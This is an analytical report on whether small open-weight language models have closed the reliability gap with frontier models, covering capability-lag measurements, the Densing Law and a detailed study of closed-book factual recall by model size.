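# Have small language models closed the reliability gap with frontier models?

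## What counts as small, what counts as reliable, and how a gap is measured

A small language model is a text-generating neural network small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card. Frontier models are the most capable systems at a given time, and most of them run only in data centres. Mistral AI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers have published small models since 2023, and these have repeatedly matched test scores that frontier models first reached less than a year earlier.

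Test scores of that kind measure capability, roughly how many hard questions a model gets right. Reliability is how far a user can depend on the answers. It includes whether the model states falsehoods with confidence, admits when it has no answer, keeps to the document it was given, and gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. The reliability gap is the difference between small and frontier models in these respects. It need not shrink when the capability gap does, because a model can gain twenty points on a science exam and still invent citations as often as before.

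### Parameters, weights and size classes

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, commonly called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input text into output. Developers usually put the count in the model's name, so Mistral 7B has about 7 billion. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of openly available models, uses "open-weight" only for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. Developers who call a model open often release only the weights, not the training data.

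In this report, a small model is an open-weight model with at most about 15 billion total parameters. Open-weight models of up to 40 billion are single-GPU models, because they fit in the memory of one consumer graphics card (GPU). The 40-billion limit comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Users commonly compress each weight to four bits, which takes up about 0.54 bytes per parameter. The running memory of a conversation takes another 6.6 gibibytes, and software overhead takes about 2. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 29.8 gibibytes, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters; the older RTX 4090 has room for about 27 billion. The 15-billion limit is more of a convention. At the same compression, a model of that size needs about 8 gigabytes for its weights, which an ordinary laptop can spare.

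The word "total" matters because mixture-of-experts models hold many blocks of parameters but activate only a few for each piece of text. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B holds 35 billion parameters and activates 3 billion. It runs about as fast as a small model but needs the memory of a much larger one, so it counts as a single-GPU model. Epoch AI notes that sparse models of this kind perform better than ordinary dense models with the same number of active parameters, but worse than dense models with the same total.

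Companies do not disclose the sizes of the cheap commercial models they sell as "mini", "nano" or "Haiku", so it is unclear whether these models count as small. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as "size unknown" and presumes that it is much bigger than 27 billion parameters. A good score from such a model shows what a cheap service can do, but not what a 15-billion-parameter model can do, so these models serve only as supporting evidence.

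### The main releases since 2023

The table compares the main small-model families with frontier models. The frontier model is the best-scoring model from any developer on the day the small model was released. Numbers in brackets are scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

Dates and scores up to 2025 come mostly from Epoch AI. Phi-2 and the first Gemma are dated only by the month they were announced. The Qwen3.5 dates come from the release log of Qwen, Alibaba's model team. The score for Qwen3.5-9B comes from survival8 (2026), a personal blog and a weak source. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* reports the two scores from August 2026. Alibaba measured both, including the one for Meta's competing model.

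Epoch AI's GPQA table ends in August 2025, so for early 2026 the frontier model is the one with the highest score Epoch AI published on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. For August 2026, it is Claude Fable 5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists that model as the leader on 17 June, but a later model may have overtaken it by August.

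| Date | Release | Frontier model of the same date |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 7B and 13B (Meta) | Claude 2 (35) |
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral 7B (18) | Claude 2 (35) |
| December 2023 | Phi-2, 2.7B (Microsoft) | GPT-4 Preview (42) |
| February 2024 | Gemma 1, 2B and 7B (Google) | GPT-4 Preview (42) |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 8B (30) | Claude 3 Opus (47) |
| 23 April 2024 | Phi-3 Medium, 14B (33) | Claude 3 Opus (47) |
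| 24 June 2024 | Gemma 2 9B; single-GPU: 27B (36) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (54) |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (26) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (54) |
| 19 September 2024 | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B (Alibaba) | o1-mini high (62) |
| 24 September 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B, 3B and 11B | o1-mini high (62) |
| 12 December 2024 | Phi-4, 15B (57.5) | o1 (75) |
| 12 March 2025 | Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B; single-GPU: 27B (43) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (79) |
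| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3 14B (60) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (84) |
| 30 April 2025 | Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 15B (68.9) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (84) |
| 24 February 2026 | Single-GPU: Qwen3.5 27B and 35B-A3B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 2 March 2026 | Qwen3.5 0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B (9B: 81.7) | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 2 April 2026 | Gemma 4 E2B and E4B; single-GPU: 26B and 31B | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| August 2026 | Single-GPU: Qwen3.8 27B (89.2), Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta, 83.5) | Claude Fable 5 |

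Google later added a 12-billion-parameter model to the middle of its range, designed for laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, as *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model* reports. By contrast, Alibaba's August 2026 pair of models had 2.4 trillion and 27 billion parameters, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Some of the most impressive recent "small" results thus come from models about twice the size of the largest models in the small class.

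### The parts of reliability

No single score captures reliability. Factual recall is answering factual questions correctly from the model's parameters alone, without documents or search. Abstention is a reply that declines to answer or says that the model does not know. Accuracy in long answers is the share of separate claims that are true, for example in a one-page biography. Faithfulness is whether the document given to a model supports everything in its answer. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, an average gap between the two. Robustness is whether performance holds when the question is reworded, reformatted, altered or repeated.

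Discrimination, as distinct from calibration, is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual score is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. In the literature, "hallucination" can mean either a confident statement that is false or a confident statement that a supplied document does not support. A summary can therefore be entirely true and still contain hallucinations in the second sense.

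In practice, a model can do well on one part of reliability and badly on another. A model that declines every question never hallucinates but is useless. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has poor recall. An average over all the parts would hide the trade-offs that a user of a small model has to make.

### How fast capability has caught up

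Any claim about reliability needs to be compared with capability, for which the data are much better. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson, 15 August 2025) found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data run to 6 August 2025.

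For each benchmark, Somala and Emberson took the record-setting models in each group, fitted a straight line of score against release date, and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines to get the lag. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but that index includes both of those tests, so its result is not independent of theirs. The lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

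LM Arena is the only one of the four without a fixed answer key, and it shows by far the longest lag. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. LM Arena's votes are consistent with that warning, though voters reward style as well as substance. The single-GPU models are still gaining ground there, rising 125 rating points a year against 80 for frontier models.

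A second complication is that the study's size limit rose from 28 to 40 billion parameters when the RTX 5090 replaced the RTX 4090. Part of the catching up therefore came from better hardware that could run bigger models, and none of it is specific to models under 15 billion parameters.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) repeated the finding in December without new data. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, shows no later edition through October 2026. Two rough checks are possible with 2026 figures.

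The first method compares ECI scores. Epoch AI gives a score of 144.9 to Qwen 3.5 Flash, released on 25 February 2026, which it identifies as a hosted copy of the 35B-A3B model. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored 147.3, so the single-GPU model was about ten months behind, though its score has a wide margin of error.

The other check gives a shorter lag. Willison reports that in August 2026 Qwen3.8-27B stood one point below GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, on the Artificial Analysis index. yaroslavvb had matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, which would put the 27-billion-parameter model roughly five months behind. The evidence is thin because, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, the release came without a complete like-for-like comparison with earlier Qwen models and open competitors.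 Together, the two checks give no reason to abandon the range of 6 to 12 months and no strong reason to narrow it.

Reports on open models often quote a shorter lag, but that figure is for the best open-weight models of any size, not only small ones. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that these models trailed the frontier by 3 months on average, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026 it put the lag since January at 4 months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The method is lenient because it counts an open model as caught up once it beats an older frontier model in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag from 4 months to 6.

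The lag is longer in other domains. Epoch AI lists 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity (October 2026) and about 7 months on a furniture-assembly reasoning test (September 2026). Most of the models that set these records are too large to run on a laptop, so the open-versus-closed lag is at best a lower limit on the lag for small models.

### The Densing Law

A different way to describe the same progress is to ask how many parameters a given score requires. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, built a measure for this that they call capability density. They trained a family of reference models with between 5 million and 0.8 billion parameters. From these they fitted a curve that predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting the text of worked answers, from its size and the amount of training data. With stronger models added, they fitted a second, S-shaped curve from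 loss to test score. Running both curves backwards turns any score S into an effective size: the number of parameters that a reference model would need for that score after training on one trillion tokens (word pieces). Density is the ratio of effective to actual size N:

density = effective size(S) / N

A 4-billion-parameter model that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open base models, densities rose from below 0.1 for the first Llama in February 2023 to about 3 for Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B in 2024. The highest density at each date followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

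ln(maximum density) = A·t + B

Here t is the number of days since the first Llama, and A is about 0.0073, which means a doubling about every 95 days. The preprint's headline figure is 3.3 months. The more familiar 3.5 months comes from the November 2025 journal version, which covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model can match the best scores from three and a half months earlier with half the parameters.

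The law describes the densest models at each date, so it does not give a timetable for small models overtaking large ones. If developers apply the same improvements to a 9-billion-parameter model and to a frontier model, both get denser and the gap between them can stay the same.

The law also predicts lags poorly. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that OpenAI has not confirmed. Reaching 14 billion from there takes seven halvings, which the law puts at 3.5 months each, or about two years in total. Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, passed the GPQA Diamond score of GPT-4's June 2023 version after ten months. One explanation is that the largest models are seldom the densest. Xiao and colleagues make this point about Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers could not optimise training at that scale as fully as for a small model.

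Researchers disagree somewhat about what drives the trend. Epoch AI attributes the short lag partly to distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from and found that only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density. They suspect that the others had too little training after compression.

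The choice of tests matters most for reliability. The law is based on how base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, score on five benchmarks of general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model abstains, stays faithful to a document or reports sensible confidence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no comparable gain per parameter for stored facts.

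### Three measures of a gap

The point gap is the frontier score minus the small-model score on one date, in percentage points. The time lag is the time from when a frontier model first reaches a score to when a small model first does. The fixed-size trend is the change in score per month of release date among models with the same parameter count, and it doesn't use frontier scores. Epoch AI's compiled GPQA Diamond scores allow a worked example for models of at most 15 billion parameters.

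| First small model at the level | Level | First frontier model at the level | Time lag | Frontier score on the small model's release date | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium, 23 April 2024 | 33% | Claude 2, 11 July 2023 | 287 days | 47 (Claude 3 Opus) | 14 |
| Phi-4, 12 December 2024 | 57% | o1-mini high, 12 September 2024 | 91 days | 75 (o1) | 17.5 |
| EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, 19 March 2025 | 62% | o1-mini high, 12 September 2024 | 188 days | 79 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 16.4 |
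| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 30 April 2025 | 68% | o1, 5 December 2024 | 146 days | 84 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 15.1 |

From the release of Phi-3 Medium to that of EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, a model from the South Korean company LG, the time lag behind frontier models fell from 287 to 188 days, but the point gap rose from 14 to 16.4. Whether small models appear to be catching up therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in days or points.

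Both are right, because the point gap is roughly the time lag multiplied by the speed of the frontier. In the 287 days before Phi-3 Medium, the frontier rose from the 33% level at about 1.5 points a month. In the 188 days before EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, as models that reason at length before answering arrived, the rate was about 2.7 points a month. The small models' time lag was shorter, but the frontier was improving almost twice as fast.

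Both changes are less certain than they look. On a test of 198 questions, 2.4 points is about five questions, so the point gap is best read as unchanged. The time lag depends on the score level chosen, because frontier scores rise in steps. EXAONE-Deep-7.8B scored 62.6% and o1-mini high scored 62.0%. If the level is set at 62.5%, o1 becomes the first frontier model to reach it, and the lag drops from 188 days to 104.

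The measured lag also depends on where the score comes from. EXAONE-Deep-7.8B has no Artificial Analysis index value in the same data, so its GPQA score probably comes from its developer, and Epoch AI observes that developers' figures tend to be slightly high. Qwen3 14B, which does have an index value, reached 60% on 29 April 2025, 229 days after o1-mini. By that measure, the lag shortened by a fifth rather than a third.

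Scores from 2026 reverse the disagreement, since the gap in points now suggests convergence but the gap in days does not. If the 81.7 that survival8 gives for Qwen3.5-9B is right, a small model reached the 81% level by 2 March 2026, up to 342 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it on 25 March 2025. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives a score of 91.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already available by then, so the gap in points was at least 9.6.

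The trend at a fixed model size is consistently more encouraging. From Phi-3 Medium to Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, two Microsoft models of 14 to 15 billion parameters, the score rose by 35.9 points in a year, or 2.9 points a month. *Small models, big threats* (2026) used public leaderboard data on more than 5,000 open models and also found that performance at a given size has risen over time. But this trend does not measure the gap, because frontier models improve too. Mistral 7B scored 18 in autumn 2023 and EXAONE-Deep-7.8B scored 62.6 in March 2025, a gain of 44.6 points at nearly the same size. Over the same period, the frontier score rose from 35 to 79, a gain of 44 points.

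The fixed-size trend is enough to show whether small models have become more reliable, but judging whether they have closed a gap requires at least one of the other two measures, preferably both.

### What distorts the measures

A test can't measure how weak a model is if the model scores below the test's floor. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond earns 25%, so Mistral 7B's score of 18% shows only that it could not do the test, and the 17-point gap to Claude 2 is a poor measure of how far behind it was. yaroslavvb notes the same problem on the current Artificial Analysis index, where 2023 models all sit near the bottom in a mostly random order.

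Floor effects also make progress look sudden. In an informal coding test reported in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (Couch, 2026), three laptop-sized models, including Qwen3 14B, all scored 0%. Four months later, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B both scored 90%, in the same range as frontier models, which scored 80 to 100%. When a task is scored only as pass or fail, a model can get better at most of the steps and still score 0%. The newer models are also larger than the ones they replaced, so part of the jump comes from size.

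A benchmark's ceiling also limits the point gap. Frontier models score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, so they have fewer than ten points left to gain, and the gap has to shrink as small models improve, whatever happens on harder tasks. This is probably partly why the point gap at the release of Qwen3.5-9B looks small compared with a lag of up to eleven months.

A change in the test can create a false trend. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B a score of 33 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, while Epoch AI's 2025 data give the much smaller gpt-oss-20B a score of 49. The smaller model appears 16 points better because Artificial Analysis replaced part of the test set between the two measurements. Test settings also affect scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 68 on GPQA in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* and 79 in Epoch AI's data, where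 it could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. A series that takes its frontier score from one source and its small-model score from another can easily misstate the gap by ten points.

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, have entered the training data. Xiao and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem for their density estimates, along with synthetic training data that push models towards the benchmarks. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for public tests. Both problems inflate small models' scores and make the gap look narrower than it is.

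Lastly, the time lag has no definite value if no small model has reached the level in question. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond on 5 December 2024. When Epoch AI's data ended on 6 August 2025, the best small model had scored 68.9%, so the lag at the 75% level was more than 244 days. Averaging only over the levels that small models did reach leaves out such cases and understates the delay. For these cases, the time lag can only be given as a minimum, and the comparison has to rely on the point gap.

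## Recalling facts without a source

Researchers measure factual recall with closed-book tests. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of little-known facts, gives the model only the question, with no sources, reference answers or tools. A small model running offline on a laptop also has no sources or tools by default.

A model can work out the answers to some closed-book questions, such as a multiplication it has never seen. But if it has never come across the founding year of Hunan Normal University, it cannot derive 1938 from anything else. Since universities mostly date from between 1500 and today, it can narrow the guess to roughly 500 years. Picking out the right one takes about nine more bits of information (2⁹ is 512). Better reasoning cannot supply those bits, so a model that did not store the year during training has to guess.

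Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated from controlled experiments that language models can store only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. If that is right, a small model has to leave out facts that a large one can keep, however well its developer trains it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the 2026 study that found no gain per parameter for stored facts, tests this idea on real models. Its only author is Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI.

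### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li assembled 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, nearly all easy. About 82% of its candidate questions landed in the two lowest tiers, regardless of the obscurity requested in the prompt. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and 97 are handwritten or carried over from earlier versions. The remaining 345 ask about computer scientists. The model has to name the person's subfield and also one paper, system, institution or co-author, because a model can often guess a popular subfield even if its training data doesn't mention the person.

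Li then used six landmark models to sort the questions into tiers. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark answers it correctly and the next smaller landmark does not. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, which were about 15% of the candidates.

| Tier | Landmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway (Oslo) |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Composer of the Enigma Variations (Elgar) |
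| 3 | Qwen3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park (1980) |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine (1810) |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of Universitas Imelda Medan (2019) |
| 7 | None of the six | Country of Tadekho Hill (Canada) |

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, marks each answer as correct, wrong or a refusal. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or refusal earns none, so guessing never lowers a model's score. On researcher questions, an answer that gives the right subfield but no supporting evidence can earn half a point. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores, so the obscure tiers count as much as the easy ones. Li later removed 89 questions, nearly all because they used ambiguous names, and the current results use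 the remaining 1,311.

### Recall grows with the logarithm of size

Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion:

accuracy = 0.159 · log₁₀(N) + 0.242

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. The fit has an R² of 0.910, so size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points, and doubling them adds just under 5. The fit predicts 38.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.2%.

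Individual models can still fall far from the line. Among those with 8 or 9 billion parameters, scores range from 34.0% for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 to 45.9% for Mistral's Ministral 8B, a gap equal to the gain expected from two and a half doublings in size. Li also excluded some outliers from the fit, including models that refuse an unusual number of questions. On a broader set of 100 models, size explains 81% of the variation.

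The overall score doesn't show where small models fall short. The next table gives the percentage correct in each tier for one small and one frontier model from 2023, and one of each from 2026. Qwen3.5 9B ran with its thinking mode on, so it could reason before answering.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 93 | 88 | 45 | 19 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 37.6 |
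| GPT-4 (2023) | 99 | 99 | 97 | 82 | 67 | 26 | 9 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | 98 | 95 | 68 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 20 | 82.6 |

The gap between the small and frontier models fell from 11 points to 5 for common reference knowledge (tier 2) and from 52 to 31 in tier 3. In tier 5 it grew from 60 to 87, because the frontier model improved and the small one barely changed. Small models now answer questions such as who composed a famous piece of music about as well as frontier models did in 2023, but they are hardly better than Mistral 7B on questions such as when a small town was founded.

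A fact's tier seems to depend on how often training text states that fact, which is not the same as how famous its subject is. For example, thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. On a subset of 78 Wikidata questions, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.77 with the subject's page views on English Wikipedia. But for the most prominent entities, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year only 47%.

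### Release date adds almost nothing

If small models were catching up on recall, a recent model should know more than an older one of the same size. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models of known size, released between 27 September 2023 and 12 June 2026, with a regression that includes both size and date:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀(N) + β₂ · months

The fixed-size trend, β₂, was +0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points a month. Its 95% interval, from -0.0004 to +0.0033, includes zero, so the trend is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

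Under the Densing Law, the size needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months, which implies a much faster rise than the measured one. With Li's size-only slope of 0.149 for these 100 models, one halving corresponds to a gain of 0.149 · log₁₀(2), or 0.045 (4.5 points), which is +0.0129 a month over 3.5 months. The measured trend is a tenth of that, and the top of its interval is about a quarter.

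Newer open models recall more facts on average, by almost a point a month in a regression that leaves out model size. Nearly all of that gain disappears when the regression includes size, because newer open models also tend to be larger.

Li then ran the same kind of regression on scores that developers had published for other benchmarks. The first column shows the share of the variation in scores that model size alone explains, and the second shows the monthly change at a fixed size.

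| Benchmark | Open-weight models | R² against size | Points a month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 |

Among models of the same size, scores rise faster on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning, and those scores also depend less on model size. Scores on GPQA Diamond rise about 24 points a year at a fixed size, while scores on the two tests of pure recall hardly change.

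The SimpleQA row is weaker support than it looks. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, and Li found scores without search or other tools for only ten open-weight models. Developers publish such scores mainly for their larger models because the smallest ones score close to the lowest possible score, which makes any trend look flatter. The ten models also differ in size, so their scores can't show how small Gemma, Phi or Qwen models changed from one generation to the next. These scores are therefore consistent with a flat trend in small models, but they could not have revealed a modest rise.

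### How long catching up would take

A 1-trillion-parameter model is 125 times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, a difference of 2.1 powers of ten. The regression on size and date predicts 14.45 more points for each power of ten, or a gap of about 30 points. The regression on size alone predicts 14.9 points for each power of ten, or a gap of about 31. Qwen3.5 9B scored 30.1 points below Kimi K2.5, which is close to both predictions.

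A series of 8-billion-parameter models that improves by 0.13 points a month would need about 19 years to make up 30 points. It would need just under 8 years at 0.33 points a month, the top of the interval, and two years at the rate the Densing Law implies.

All three figures hold the larger model's performance fixed. The regression gives models of every size the same monthly gain, so a new trillion-parameter model would always lead a new small one by 30 points. On this evidence, small models could at best match today's large models, and only after many years.

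The estimate also depends on which models are included and how the data are adjusted. When Li left out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the trend rose to 0.20 points a month and came close to statistical significance (p = 0.06), which would shorten the wait to about 13 years. Adjusting for whether a model used thinking lowered the trend to 0.08 points a month and lengthened the wait to more than 30 years. Less than three years of data cannot support a forecast that long. It is safer to conclude that small models are not catching up on factual recall within months, as they do on science exams.

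### Scores by generation

The individual results behind the regression show the same pattern more concretely, but they come from the same study, so they are not an independent test. The table pairs small models with the study's best-scoring frontier model available at the time. Like Li's ranking, it leaves out Google's Gemini 3 models because Gemini 3.1 Pro was used to help set the tiers, which made its score too high.

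| Date | Small model | Score | Frontier model | Score | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 37.6 | GPT-4 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 43.8 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72.2 | 28.4 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72.2 | 33.0 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4, 15B | 43.2 | o1 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 14B | 43.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 35.9 |
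| March 2026 | Qwen3.5 9B | 44.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 35.4 |

Recall rose by 0.3 points between Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, models almost two years apart. GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 52 points between the same two models, if the blog figure for Qwen is right. The point gap in recall between small and frontier models has stayed the same or widened slightly, and it is now 38.5 points against GPT-5.5.

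In recall, the small models in the study lag GPT-4 by at least three years, since none had matched the June 2023 version by June 2026. The best of them, Ministral 8B, was still 23 points behind it and 16 points behind the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, a small model passed the June 2023 GPT-4 within ten months.

Google's larger single-GPU models show a similar plateau. Gemma 2 27B scored 42.8, Gemma 3 27B 46.5 and Gemma 4 31B 47.0. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B scored 43.5, slightly less than Llama 3 8B, which has well under half as many parameters. Microsoft's Phi models rose from 28.9 for Phi-3 Mini to 43.2 for Phi-4, but Phi-4 is almost four times as large, and the difference in size accounts for eight or nine of those 14 points.

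Alibaba's models fit the pattern less well. Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.4, Qwen3 8B 42.2 and Qwen3.5 9B 44.1. Among Alibaba's single-GPU models, Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 44.8 and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, released ten months later, scored 54.8. The extra parameters account for about one of those ten points. The remaining nine amount to 0.9 points a month, not far below the pace of the Densing Law.

Part of the rise may come from how Li built the test. Tiers 3 and above consist of questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong, which holds its score down, and the later Qwen models in the comparison had thinking switched on. Tiers 4 and above also consist of questions that Qwen3 32B got wrong, and another Qwen model trained on similar data would probably miss many of the same facts. I doubt this explains the whole ten-point jump, so the Qwen3.5 result remains the best evidence in the study that recall at a given size can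 improve.

### What thinking adds

Li compared 30 pairs in which the same model ran with and without its thinking mode. Thinking improved accuracy in 18 of them, and the average change was +2.3 points. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, which suggests that thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has partly learned but cannot produce facts it never stored.

The extremes of the range, +17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and -11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have more to do with how often the models answer. Without thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34% of tier 5 right and only 2% wrong, and refused most of the rest. With thinking, it got 84% right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often with thinking than without.

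None of the pairs includes a model known to be small. The smallest with a published size, Tencent's Hunyuan A13B, has 80 billion parameters in total and gained 3.7 points from thinking. If small models gain about the average of 2.3 points, thinking helps them less than half as much as doubling their size would.

### How well the result stands up

There was reason to doubt the first version of the study. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran its code and found that it raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Scores could be negative because that version deducted a point for each wrong answer. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or incorrect. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper,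 code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed the work before he posted it.

The flat trend, which the first version had put at -0.0010 a month across 96 models, held up under the same scrutiny. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted the regression with adjustments for developer and model family, without thinking variants, without the open-weight landmark models, and with and without the hidden floor. The trend stayed within 0.004 of zero every time, well below the Densing Law's prediction. They add that the law was never meant to cover factual recall, so the result limits where it applies but doesn't refute it.

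This reanalysis used the same questions, and a replication with new ones would be more useful. Li estimates that generating a new set takes a few hours of computing. New questions could also cover a wider range of subjects, because 43% of the existing questions in the three hardest tiers are about computer scientists, whom few users ask about. A Stanford catalogue entry, AIMS's *IKP*, lists the models' answers to each question for further reanalysis.

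Counting refusals as ignorance is a more serious problem when comparing individual models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model. Sonnet 4 is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge. The drop from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B looks similar. On tier 5 questions, the older model got 12% right and 40% wrong, while the newer one got 3% right and 3% wrong and declined nearly all the rest.

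If models have generally started refusing more often, this could therefore hide real gains in stored knowledge. The two scoring methods help test for this. Under the first, wrong answers carry no penalty, so a model that starts refusing can only lose points. Under the second, each wrong answer loses a point, so refusing raises the model's score on hard questions, where most of its guesses were wrong. More refusals should push the trend down under the first method and up under the second, but the trend was close to zero under both. Refusals probably distort individual scores a lot but have little effect on the overall trend.

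The choice of landmarks also distorts the results. Four of the six are Qwen models, and tier 1 consists of questions that Qwen2.5 0.5B answered correctly. It scored 94% on that tier, while its successors Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 47% and 46%. Selecting the questions this way favors Qwen2.5 0.5B, so the gap doesn't show that Alibaba's smallest models lost half their knowledge.

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be measured by its total parameters or by the parameters active for each piece of text. Among the 41 such models in Li's fit, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall, and active parameters explained 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC think this contrast is overstated because the active counts fall in a narrow range, but total size was still the better predictor. When Li measured size by active parameters, the trend rose to 0.84 points a month, about two thirds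 of the Densing Law's rate. Newer models are more often mixtures with many inactive parameters, and those parameters also store facts.

For users, more memory improves recall more reliably than faster computing does. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B scored almost 11 points higher than Qwen3.5 9B, although it activates only a third as many parameters. It needs about four times the memory.

A model that fails to answer a question may still have stored the fact. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) report that frontier models encode nearly all the facts they were tested on but often fail to recall them. Small models may simply store fewer of those facts. If they also store facts they fail to recall, better training could raise their scores without adding parameters. The flat trend since 2023 would then reflect how developers have trained small models so far, and scores would still be some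 way below the limit set by storage.

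## Admitting ignorance instead of guessing

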